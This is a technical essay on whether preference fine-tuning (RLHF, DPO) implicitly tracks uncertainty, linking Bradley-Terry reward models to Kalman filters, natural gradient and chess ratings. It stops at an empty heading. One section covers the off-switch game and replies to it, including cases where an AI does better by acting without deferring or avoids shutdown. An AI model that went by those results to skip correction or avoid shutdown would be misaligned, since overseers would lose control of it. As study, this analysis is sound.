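# Does fine-tuning on human feedback implicitly track uncertainty about preferences?

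## What would it mean to track uncertainty about preferences?

Fine-tuning on human feedback is a late stage in training a language model. People read pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it produces more answers like the ones people preferred. This procedure yields a best guess about what people want. It is less clear whether it also produces, without being designed to, some record of how reliable that guess is.

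A developer wants to know whether people prefer a brief or a thorough answer to a medical question. In one case, the developer has asked 100 annotators (people paid to judge answers), and 50 chose each answer. In another, the developer has asked no one. The best guess in both cases is that half of people prefer the brief answer. But one more vote should change almost nothing in the first case, while in the second it would be the only evidence. A system that tracks uncertainty must therefore end up in a different state in each case, even though its best guess is the same.

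Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write $\theta$ for the unknown share and $D$ for the votes:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ is how plausible each share was before the votes, $p(D \mid \theta)$ is how probable those votes would be if $\theta$ were the true share, and $p(D)$ rescales the result to sum to one. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over the share given the votes. Suppose the prior is flat, meaning that every share from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. With no votes, the posterior is the same as the prior, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. After the even split, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.05. One more vote for the brief answer would move the mean to 0.67 if nobody had voted before, and to 0.505 after the even split.

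With many unknowns, the spread becomes a matrix, the posterior covariance. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual parameters, and the other entries describe how errors in two parameters go together. Its inverse is the precision, which grows as evidence comes in. A Bayesian learner such as the Kalman filter carries both an estimate and a covariance, and updates both with each observation. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, carries only the estimate:

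$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the loss $L$ measures how badly they fit the data, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. The formula has no term for a width.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey the standard pipeline from a statistician's point of view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The pipeline begins with a model that developers have already trained to imitate good human-written answers. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers to a prompt $x$. Call the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. Annotators often also indicate how strongly they prefer the chosen answer. Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an early interface with an eight-point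 scale running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. Developers still reduced these ratings to a binary signal for training, which discarded the strength of each preference.

The Bradley-Terry model links votes to a hidden score, the reward $r$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A reward model is a network, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, which developers fit to $n$ comparisons by minimising

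$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

Only differences in reward affect the loss, since adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. The loss also has no term for who cast each vote.

Developers then tune the language model to score well on the fitted reward, with a penalty for moving away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

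In this KL-regularised objective, $\pi$ is the tuned model's distribution over answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model's, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The developer sets $\beta$, which controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The objective above has an exact solution,

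$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Because $Z$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. That leaves a loss on the language model itself. Write $g_\theta(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the reward that the model's own probabilities imply for an answer $y$. The loss is then the reward model's loss with $g_\theta$ in place of $r$:

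$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) combines the older pipeline's two stages into one, under the same Bradley-Terry assumption. Each gradient step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

Now put the two cases through this machinery. Let $d$ be the difference in reward between the brief and the thorough answer, and treat it as a free number that starts at zero. If nobody has voted, no term of the loss contains $d$, and it stays at zero. After the even split, 50 votes pull $d$ up, 50 pull it down with equal force, the gradient is zero, and $d$ again stays where it was. The reward model comes out identical, and so does the tuned language model, which keeps the odds between the two answers that the starting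 model had. (In a real network prompts share parameters, so comparisons on other questions would move $d$ as well.)

The summed loss does differ in curvature, though. Its second derivative with respect to $d$ is $n\,\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$, which is 25 after the even split and 0 when nobody has voted. This number is the precision that the votes supply about $d$. The information about width is therefore in the shape of the loss around the parameters, not in the parameters themselves. It is easily lost even there, because training code normally averages the loss over the dataset. If these votes were the whole dataset, the curvature of the average would be 0.25 for an even split among 100 people or 100,000.

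### Three things called uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, and more data would reduce it. *AERO* (2026), a method for deciding which comparisons to collect, discusses it as the mutual information $I$ between a prediction and the model's parameters. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models with explicit error bars, gives the same decomposition of the total uncertainty $H$ about a vote $Y$ on a pair of answers $X$:

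$$H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; \theta) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y \mid X, \theta)\big]$$

The last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the parameters. In both of the opening cases, the total uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin. With the flat prior from above, the epistemic part is about 0.28 bits when nobody has voted and about 0.007 bits after the even split. An ordinary reward model outputs one score per answer, so it has no separate output for the epistemic part.

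Disagreement is real variation between people's preferences, and more data from the same people would not remove it. It accounts for the remaining 0.99 bits only if the annotators have firm preferences, with perhaps half wanting brevity and half wanting detail. All 100 might instead be indifferent and have picked at random. Asking the same people again would distinguish these cases, because only firm preferences would produce consistent answers. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this distinction because, as *RewardUQ* explains, it assumes one deterministic reward function and attributes all the randomness to the act of voting. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that, as a result, disagreement shrinks the reward margin between two answers and never appears as uncertainty. A margin near zero can therefore mean that people are split, that they are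 indifferent, or that nobody asked them to compare the answers.

Some designs measure uncertainty from missing data separately from disagreement among people. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the first by the spread among several separately parameterised networks, and the second by the spread among annotators' ratings. This helps with measurement but doesn't settle what a reward model should estimate when people disagree. Liu and colleagues list average utility, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility and a robust aggregate as candidates, and the data don't determine which one to use.

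Intent uncertainty concerns what a single user wants from a single request. Someone who writes "make this shorter" may want a tenth of the text cut or may want one sentence. *Position* (2025), a paper on how language-model agents should handle uncertainty, calls this underspecification. It argues that the usual distinction between missing knowledge and irreducible noise does not fit a conversation, where the task itself may be unclear at the start and a question can clear it up. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), citing earlier work, adds that the line between the two depends on the modeller. A known even split in preferences is irreducible for someone modelling the whole population, but an assistant that knows about the split can still find out what its own user wants by asking one question.

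### Where the uncertainty could sit, and what "implicitly" requires

Besides the parameters, a training run produces optimiser statistics that might serve as a record of precision. Adam, which is widely used, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. The model doesn't use these averages when it answers users, and developers commonly leave them out when they release the model.

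The weights together with the loss curvature around them are a better-known candidate. The two opening cases differed in this curvature, which was 25 in one and 0 in the other. A Laplace approximation turns the curvature into a Gaussian posterior centred on the trained weights. Computing the curvature requires the training data or a substitute, and ordinary text generation never uses it.

Output probabilities are easier to obtain. A reward model implies a probability that people will prefer one answer to another, and a language model gives a probability to every answer it could write. But a probability of one half fits both a question on which people are evenly split and one they were never asked, so a single probability can be perfectly calibrated on votes without representing epistemic uncertainty.

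Finally, some beliefs form while the model reads a conversation. Its weights stay fixed, but its activations change with every message. If a user rejects two long drafts, the model's prediction of what that user wants can become more precise. Any belief the system has about a user who took no part in training has to form this way.

A quantity in any of these places tracks uncertainty *implicitly* if it varies with the evidence as a posterior would and nobody trained the system to make it do so. It must shrink as comparisons accumulate, most of all for the questions they bear on, and stay large where there are no comparisons. It must therefore differ between a question on which the comparisons split evenly and one with no comparisons at all. A number that is larger on hard prompts does not qualify on that basis alone. An ensemble that a developer built to produce error bars does not qualify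 either, because it tracks uncertainty explicitly.

A system can also meet the condition too easily. Every smooth loss has a curvature, so in a weak sense any trained network "has" a posterior that an outsider with the data could compute. Most of the practical interest is in a separate question, whether the system's own behaviour depends on the width of that posterior.

### Why it matters

One reason is over-optimisation. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model tuned hard enough against it ends up exploiting its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons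 improved the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

How much optimisation a given amount of data can support was unclear until recently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which true rewards are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $s$. A policy that stays within a KL budget $K$ of its starting point, and learns from $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

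$$s\sqrt{2 \min\{K, \, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The bound has two halves. A small KL budget limits how selectively the policy can choose, whatever it knows. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the data cannot support a gain larger than that of picking the best relevant one among them. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain of their smallest proxy model followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$), although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). The judge was again a model and not a group of people.

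The KL budget should grow logarithmically with the number of relevant comparisons. The standard objective instead uses the same KL penalty coefficient, $\beta$, for every prompt, whether it resembles thousands of training comparisons or none. A system with usable epistemic uncertainty could stay closer to the reference model on prompts where it has little evidence about preferences.

Choosing which questions to put to people is another use, and there is money in it: Lambert gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller data contract. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, the Fisher information from one comparison (the expected amount it tells about the parameters) is

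$$\sigma(1-\sigma)\, \Delta\phi \, \Delta\phi^{\top}$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the network's internal representations of the two answers and $\sigma$ is the predicted probability of the vote. This is largest when the prediction is near one half. A naive rule would therefore keep returning to questions on which people are permanently split. *AERO* gives this as the reason to separate epistemic uncertainty from the total, which in noisy preference data can be high when there is little left to learn. A rule that looks at accumulated information avoids the trap. Liu and colleagues describe one that maximises the log-determinant of the summed Fisher information. If a question has its own direction in parameter space, asking it for the 101st time adds only $\log(101/100)$, about 0.01, to that score.

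The most ambitious argument is that uncertainty about preferences gives a robot a reason to stay under human control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot whose goal is to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can take an action worth an unknown amount $U$ to the human, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait while the human either permits it or switches the robot off. A rational human permits the action exactly when $U \geq 0$. Waiting is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, which is never less than $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$, the value of the robot's best option alone. If the robot gives some probability to $U > 0$ and some to $U < 0$, waiting is strictly better. The human's decision gives the robot useful information without any penalty for waiting, so the robot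 has a reason to leave the off switch working.

The argument depends on the width of the robot's belief as well as its mean. For a Gaussian belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and a human who sometimes errs, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = s^2 \, \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_H'(U)\big] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the human permits the action, $\pi_H'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. A robot with too small a variance will be hard to correct. Making the variance as large as possible is no solution, because the robot then becomes useless. In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the value to the human peaked when the robot's variance equalled that of the correct Bayesian posterior. So what the argument calls for is uncertainty that tracks the evidence, and a blanket dose of doubt would not do.

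Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, replies that the guarantee rests on assumptions that real systems may not meet. He considers an assistant that may book a hotel for its user and believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 in expectation, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the user's answer misrepresents her wishes with probability $\epsilon$, the value of asking falls to $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, so above an error rate of about 1.2% the assistant expects to do better by booking without asking. Deferring hurts the assistant here, even though more information never does, because it binds the assistant to an answer that may be wrong. Neth adds that one can build such a case for any error rate above zero by making the assistant confident enough, so whether it defers depends on its prior, which is presumably as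 hard to specify as the reward was.

This defeats the guarantee, as Neth intends, but weakens the tendency less. Another assistant in his paper is less confident and thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60. By the same arithmetic, asking is worth $18 - 26\epsilon$ against 10 for booking outright, so asking remains better until the user's answers are wrong about 31% of the time. A larger gap in the original argument may be its assumption that the human sees everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and finds that an AI with private information sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play, even when the human it assists is perfectly rational.

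Applying any of this to a tuned language model takes two further steps. First, the uncertainty in the game is about what the person at the switch wants, so disagreement among past annotators gives the model a reason to ask only if it leaves the model uncertain about that person's wishes. Second, the game assumes an agent that acts on its beliefs by maximising expected utility, but Neth concedes that nothing in the transformer architecture behind current language models obviously corresponds to such a rule. A posterior that existed only in discarded optimiser statistics, or in a curvature that isn't used to generate text, would give the model no incentive to defer to anyone.

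## When is gradient training a Kalman filter?

Engineers use Kalman filters to estimate a vehicle's position from noisy measurements. One variety of gradient training performs exactly the same arithmetic as the filter and so produces a posterior covariance, which ordinary gradient descent lacks. Whether preference fine-tuning also produces one depends on how closely it resembles that variety.

### The filter for a target that stands still

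A vehicle moves between measurements, so a navigation filter alternates between predicting the movement and correcting the prediction. If the target is instead the parameter vector $\theta$ of a model of people's preferences, and those preferences don't change, only the correction remains. Write $\hat{y}_t$ for the model's prediction of observation $y_t$, $H_t$ for the derivative of that prediction with respect to $\theta$, $R_t$ for the variance of the observation around the prediction, and $P_t$ for the posterior covariance after $t$ observations. The correction is

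$$K_t = P_{t-1} H_t^{\top}\big(H_t P_{t-1} H_t^{\top} + R_t\big)^{-1}$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + K_t\,(y_t - \hat{y}_t), \qquad P_t = (I - K_t H_t)\,P_{t-1}$$

A surprising observation moves the estimate a long way if the covariance is large compared with the observation noise, and hardly at all if the covariance is comparatively small. For a nonlinear model, the filter is called "extended" because it uses $H_t$ to approximate the model linearly around the current estimate.

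The same update becomes much simpler when written in terms of the precision $P_t^{-1}$. This is the information form:

$$P_t^{-1} = P_{t-1}^{-1} + F_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - P_t \nabla \ell_t$$

Each observation adds its Fisher information, $F_t = H_t^{\top} R_t^{-1} H_t$, to the precision. The estimate then moves down the gradient of the loss $\ell_t = -\log p(y_t \mid \theta)$, multiplied by the new covariance. For a vote between two answers under the Bradley-Terry model, let $p$ be the predicted probability that the first answer wins, let $y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let $g$ be the gradient of the reward difference with respect to $\theta$. Then

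$$F_t = p(1-p)\, g g^{\top}, \qquad -\nabla \ell_t = (y - p)\, g$$

The vote $y$ appears in the step but not in the precision, so the filter's covariance depends on which comparisons people made and how uncertain the predictions were. An unexpected vote shrinks the covariance just as much as an expected one.

### Ollivier's theorem

Ordinary gradient descent has an awkward dependence on units: rescaling a parameter changes the path that training takes. The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in 1998, corrects for this by multiplying each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. Its online version handles one observation at a time and keeps a running average $J_t$ of the Fisher information:

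$$J_t = (1-\gamma_t)\, J_{t-1} + \gamma_t F_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t J_t^{-1} \nabla \ell_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\gamma_t$ sets how quickly the average forgets old values.

*Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (Ollivier, 2017) proves that online natural gradient descent and the extended Kalman filter for a fixed parameter are identical at every step when $\eta_t = \gamma_t = 1/(t+1)$ and both start from the same estimate, with $J_0 = P_0^{-1}$. The network can be any smooth function, but the loss must be the negative log-likelihood of an exponential family, a class of distributions that covers Gaussian measurements and yes-or-no votes.

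The proof is short. For an exponential family, the prediction error $y_t - \hat{y}_t$ equals $-R_t$ times the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction. The gain satisfies $K_t R_t = P_t H_t^{\top}$. Substituting both into the filter's correction, and applying the chain rule, gives the step $-P_t \nabla \ell_t$. A standard matrix identity turns the covariance update into the additive one for precision. Now define $J_t = P_t^{-1}/(t+1)$ and divide the precision update by $t+1$. The result is

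$$J_t = \frac{t}{t+1}\, J_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t+1}\, F_t$$

which is the running average above. And since $P_t = J_t^{-1}/(t+1)$, the filter's step is a natural-gradient step with learning rate $1/(t+1)$.

The theorem and its extensions amount to a dictionary:

| Kalman filter | Online natural gradient |
|---|---|
| Posterior covariance $P_t$ | $\eta_t J_t^{-1}$ |
| Prior covariance $P_0$ | Inverse of the starting Fisher matrix |
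| Equal weight on all observations | Learning rate $1/(t+1)$ |
| Fading memory | Larger or constant learning rate |
| Fading memory with a lasting prior | Regularised Fisher matrix and weight decay |

The first row matters most for preferences. $J_t$ is an average, while precision is a total. *Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration* (2026), which uses the equivalence in a navigation system, accordingly describes the filter as multiplying gradients by the inverse of the *total accumulated* Fisher information. An average doesn't show the number of votes, as in the opening example, so online natural gradient accounts for that number through its learning rate. If a developer chooses the learning rate for other reasons, it no longer does so, and $\eta_t J_t^{-1}$ is no longer a posterior covariance.

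### One reward gap, vote by vote

As an example, suppose the reward gap $d$ between answers A and B has a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and the feature difference is 1, so $g = 1$. Before any votes, $p = 0.5$. A vote for A adds Fisher information of 0.25, which raises the precision to 1.25 and lowers the variance to 0.8. The estimate moves by $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, so the predicted probability of A is now about 0.60. If the next vote is for B, it adds 0.24 to the precision, which lowers the variance to 0.67, and the estimate moves back by $0.67 \times 0.60$, almost exactly to zero.

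The table extends this to 100 alternating votes and compares it with plain gradient descent at a fixed step size of 0.8, chosen so that both methods take the same first step.

| Votes so far | Filter: precision | Filter: variance | Filter: estimate | Gradient descent: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One for A | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Then one for B | 1.49 | 0.67 | about 0 | −0.08 |
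| 100, alternating | about 26 | about 0.04 | about 0 | −0.22 |

The filter ends in a different state after an even split than after no votes, so it passes the opening test. A 101st vote, for A, moves its estimate by about 0.02. The same vote moves gradient descent's estimate by 0.44, from −0.22 to 0.22, because nothing in the algorithm has changed since the first vote. The estimate will swing between those two values for as long as the votes alternate.

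Shrinking the step size over time would stop the swinging. In this one-parameter case, a schedule could match the filter's variances exactly. But a schedule normally applies to the whole network, so by the end of training the step is equally small for reward gaps estimated precisely from hundreds of votes and for gaps with no votes at all.

After the first vote, the filter's mean of 0.40 and variance of 0.80 are close to those of the exact posterior from Bayes' rule, which are 0.41 and 0.83. They are close because the sigmoid is nearly straight over the range that the prior covers. With a prior variance of 100, the filter would give a mean of 1.9 and a variance of 3.8 after one vote for A, while the exact figures are 7.9 and 38. Natural gradient still matches the filter exactly in that case, so both algorithms are overconfident, with a variance ten times too small.

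### Elo, Glicko and the width of a chess rating

Chess ratings show the same contrast. The Elo system gives each player a rating and uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. After a game, the winner's rating rises in proportion to the predicted probability that they would lose, and the loser's rating falls by the same amount. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) notes that this rule is stochastic gradient descent on the log-likelihood with a fixed step size. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, uses Elo to teach preference learning and classifies Elo's output as a point estimate without uncertainty. If the players are answers and the games are annotators' votes, Elo is a reward model without the neural network.

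Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls it Elo's fundamental weakness that it treats all ratings as equally precise. One consequence is that ratings keep jumping about even when a player's skill is well established, much like gradient descent in the table above. Glickman's earlier system, Glicko, adds a rating deviation (RD), which measures the uncertainty in each rating. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, gives an update that has the shape of the information form:

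$$\frac{1}{RD'^2} = \frac{1}{RD^2} + \frac{1}{\delta^2}, \qquad r' = r + q\, RD'^2 \sum_j w_j\,(s_j - E_j)$$

The term $1/\delta^2$ is the information in a month's games, $s_j$ is the result of game $j$, and $E_j$ is the predicted result. The constant $q$ converts to chess rating points, and the weight $w_j$ discounts games against opponents whose ratings are uncertain.

Glickman works through an invented tournament in which two players with nearly equal ratings each score only half a point. In the first round of calculation, the player rated 2265 with an RD of 70 drops to 2205, and the player rated 2255 with an RD of 200 drops to 2051. The second player loses 3.4 times as many points for a similarly poor result, and the two players' updated variances differ by a factor of about 3.6.

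*Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (Szczecinski and Tihon, 2021) derives Elo by simplifying the full Kalman filter in steps. The full filter stores a covariance for every pair of players. Glicko and TrueSkill, a rating system for online games, keep only a variance for each player. The filter reduces to Elo if we also give every player the same variance, hold it constant over time, and ignore the curvature of the log-likelihood when computing the step. Elo's step size (the "K-factor") then takes the place of the posterior variance. This explains the common practice of lowering K once many games have been played, since the variance has fallen by then.

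Szczecinski and Tihon consider a shared variance reasonable in a sports league, where everyone plays about equally often, but doubtful in online gaming, where new players face experienced ones. A preference dataset can easily resemble online gaming, with some kinds of request appearing in thousands of comparisons and others in none. Using a single learning rate amounts to assuming that every kind of request has appeared equally often.

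These simplifications may reduce accuracy only slightly, however. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill gave qualitatively similar results in almost all its experiments. So even when a reward model predicts votes well, a developer can't tell from its accuracy whether it tracks uncertainty very well or not at all.

### What a constant learning rate forgets

A learning rate of $1/(t+1)$ is often too slow in practice, particularly when training starts far from a good solution. Ollivier shows that larger rates correspond to a filter with fading memory. Before each new observation, the filter divides its covariance by $1-\lambda$, which multiplies the weight of all earlier observations by $1-\lambda$. A constant learning rate $\eta$ corresponds to $\lambda = \eta$.

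With $\eta = 0.1$, the filter in the vote example has an effective memory of about ten votes. Its precision settles near $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$ and its variance near 0.4, whether 100 people have voted or 100,000. This variance is still a kind of uncertainty, but it reflects recent evidence and no longer shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

The filter does worse on questions outside the window. If 100 comparisons arrive that have nothing to do with $d$, the filter still divides the variance of $d$ by 0.9 each time, so the variance grows by a factor of about 38,000. Ollivier points out that fading memory erases the prior exponentially fast, and gives a remedy that holds the prior's weight constant. In natural-gradient training, the remedy adds a multiple of the prior precision to the Fisher matrix and pulls the parameters gently back towards the prior mean. Machine-learning engineers already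 do both, usually to keep training stable, and call them Tikhonov regularisation and weight decay. These methods have a Bayesian meaning only when their strengths match the values determined by the learning rate and the prior.

People's preferences may also drift, in which case it is right to forget older data. *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space* (Ollivier, 2019) extends the theorem to moving targets by treating the target's whole path as the unknown parameter. The extension requires process noise that is proportional to the current covariance. Process noise is the variance a filter adds at each step to allow for unmodelled change. Glicko instead adds a fixed amount to every player's squared RD as time passes, so its treatment of time is ordinary Kalman filtering but falls outside this theorem.

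### Which conditions does preference training meet?

The dictionary applies to a training run only under the several conditions in this table. The algorithms match even without the last condition, but the covariance they share may then be a poor guide to the true posterior.

| Condition | Reward modelling | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is a log-likelihood | Yes | Yes |
| Training keeps the full Fisher matrix | No | No |
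| Learning rate and Fisher decay rate match | No | No |
| Training uses each comparison once | Only in single-pass runs | Only in single-pass runs |
| The model is nearly linear across the posterior's width | Plausible for a linear output layer on frozen features, otherwise unclear | Unclear |

Both methods meet the condition on the loss exactly, because the Bradley-Terry loss they share is a negative log-likelihood. In DPO, the coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the log-ratio between the tuned and starting models' probabilities, so each vote's Fisher information about the network's parameters scales with $\beta^2$. If the predicted probability and the gradients of the log-ratios stay the same, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces that information by a factor of 100. The width of a DPO posterior would therefore depend partly on a setting that developers usually choose for other reasons. The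 reinforcement-learning stage of the older pipeline does not fit votes, so the theorem does not apply to votes there.

Standard practice departs furthest from the filter on the Fisher matrix condition. The Stanford slides recommend Adam as the default optimiser for preference learning, and Adam's running averages have no entries for pairs of parameters. A later section discusses whether these averages still record uncertainty. A developer who tracked the full matrix would also have to choose how to compute it. The theorem uses the expected squared gradient under the model's predicted vote probabilities, while a common shortcut uses the squared gradient for the vote that occurred. If the model gives A a 90% chance, the expected value is 0.09 (times $gg^{\top}$), while the shortcut gives 0.01 when A wins and 0.81 when B wins. The shortcut's values average to 0.09 only if A does win 90% of the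 time.

Matching the two rates would be easy, but developers have no particular reason to do it. Ollivier recommends equal rates as a starting point and adds that tuning them separately may work better when the Fisher matrix is only approximate. The rates that train fastest may therefore give a poor estimate of the covariance.

The single-use condition prevents double counting. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025) applies the extended Kalman filter to neural networks in a single pass, using each observation for one update and then discarding it. If a developer ran the 100 votes through the filter three times, the precision would rise to about 76 and the variance would fall to 0.013 without any new evidence. Batches can create the opposite problem. Processing 64 comparisons at once works correctly if the code adds up their information, but training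 code usually averages the loss over the batch, and a filter built on that average would gain precision 64 times too slowly.

The remaining condition is linearity. It helps that fine-tuning starts from a capable model and often moves its weights only slightly. But the model must be nearly linear over the whole range of parameters that are plausible under the posterior, and that range is widest where comparisons are scarce. The example with a prior variance of 100 failed for this reason, even though it had only one parameter.

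### The cost of a covariance, and LoKO

The full filter takes too much storage for any large model. A covariance matrix for $n$ parameters has $n^2$ entries, so the matrix for a model with 7 billion parameters would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$. Ollivier notes that the filter also requires a separate backward pass through the network for each component of the output. Preference learning needs only one backward pass, because a vote has a single predicted probability. For the same reason, the matrix that the gain formula inverts is a single number.

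*LoKO* (Abdi, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reduces the storage needed for the covariance in two steps. It starts from LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product is added to it. For RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, this leaves about 1.25 million to train. Their full covariance would still take about 6 terabytes at 32-bit precision, so LoKO keeps only the diagonal, one variance per trainable parameter, which takes about 5 megabytes.

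A diagonal covariance is poorly suited to comparisons, because votes give information about differences between rewards. Suppose answers A and B have separate rewards, each with prior variance 1, and 100 votes split evenly between them. The full filter's variance falls to about 0.04 for the gap between the rewards but only to 0.51 for each reward, since raising both rewards equally would not change the predicted votes. A filter that discards the off-diagonal terms after every vote ends with a variance of about 0.04 for each reward and 0.08 for the gap. It therefore overstates the uncertainty about the gap and greatly understates the uncertainty about each reward, which would make it overconfident when someone compares A with a new answer.

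Abdi and colleagues tested LoKO as an optimiser, feeding the models one example at a time and recording accuracy during training. On images, LoKO beat AdamW (the usual variant of Adam) in all six settings, including by 96.1% to 66.0% with a small network on CIFAR-10 and by 97.7% to 95.1% on ImageNet100. On text, the paper's table has AdamW ahead in all six settings, for instance by 90.7% to 88.2% with RoBERTa-large on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, although the abstract reports better results for LoKO on language tasks too. None of the tasks involved human preferences, and we can't tell from accuracy whether the variances were right.

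Several of LoKO's design choices also make its variances hard to read as beliefs:

- The starting variances are random numbers between 0 and 0.2, chosen to keep training stable. With a constant starting value, the same image network tolerated variances up to about 105 on one dataset and only 0.2 on another.
- LoKO estimates the observation noise from a moving average of past errors, where the theorem would compute it from the current prediction. This raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 93.9% to 94.5%.
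- On the two smaller text datasets, training made several passes over the data, which counts the same evidence repeatedly.

LoRA adds another difficulty because training starts with $B$ at zero, and while $B$ is zero, changing $A$ doesn't affect the output. The first observation therefore carries no Fisher information about $A$, however relevant that observation is to the task.

Later work from the same group also focuses on performance. Abdi, Sun and Pan (2025), in *Bayesian Natural Gradient Fine-Tuning of CLIP Models via Kalman Filtering*, fine-tune a model that links images with text, and attribute better accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image to the Bayesian formulation. When an observation is surprising, their algorithm changes the estimate by less but still reduces the covariance by the full amount. The smaller step protects against mislabelled images. With preference data, however,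 a surprising minority vote would make the filter more confident while barely moving its estimate. Dash, Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients*, add a penalty on large gradients and include a Kalman version that never inverts the Fisher matrix. They report faster training and better generalisation than AdamW on image and language benchmarks.

A Kalman-based optimiser need not have a posterior about the data. KOALA, which *KOALA++* (2025) sets out to improve, treats the loss on a batch as a noisy measurement of the loss on the full dataset, so its covariance describes uncertainty about where the training loss is lowest. If every batch contained the full dataset, that noise would vanish, even if the dataset held only ten people's votes. For the covariance to describe uncertainty about preferences, the filter has to take the votes themselves as its measurements,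 as PreferenceEKF does for reward models.

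## What does the online Newton method keep track of?

Ollivier's theorem starts from a probability model of the votes. The online Newton step, the standard second-order algorithm in online learning theory, uses almost the same arithmetic without such a model. It builds up a matrix from past gradients and multiplies each new gradient by the inverse of that matrix. The matrix takes the place of a precision, but the theory doesn't require it to have the right magnitude.

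### Regret and the update rule

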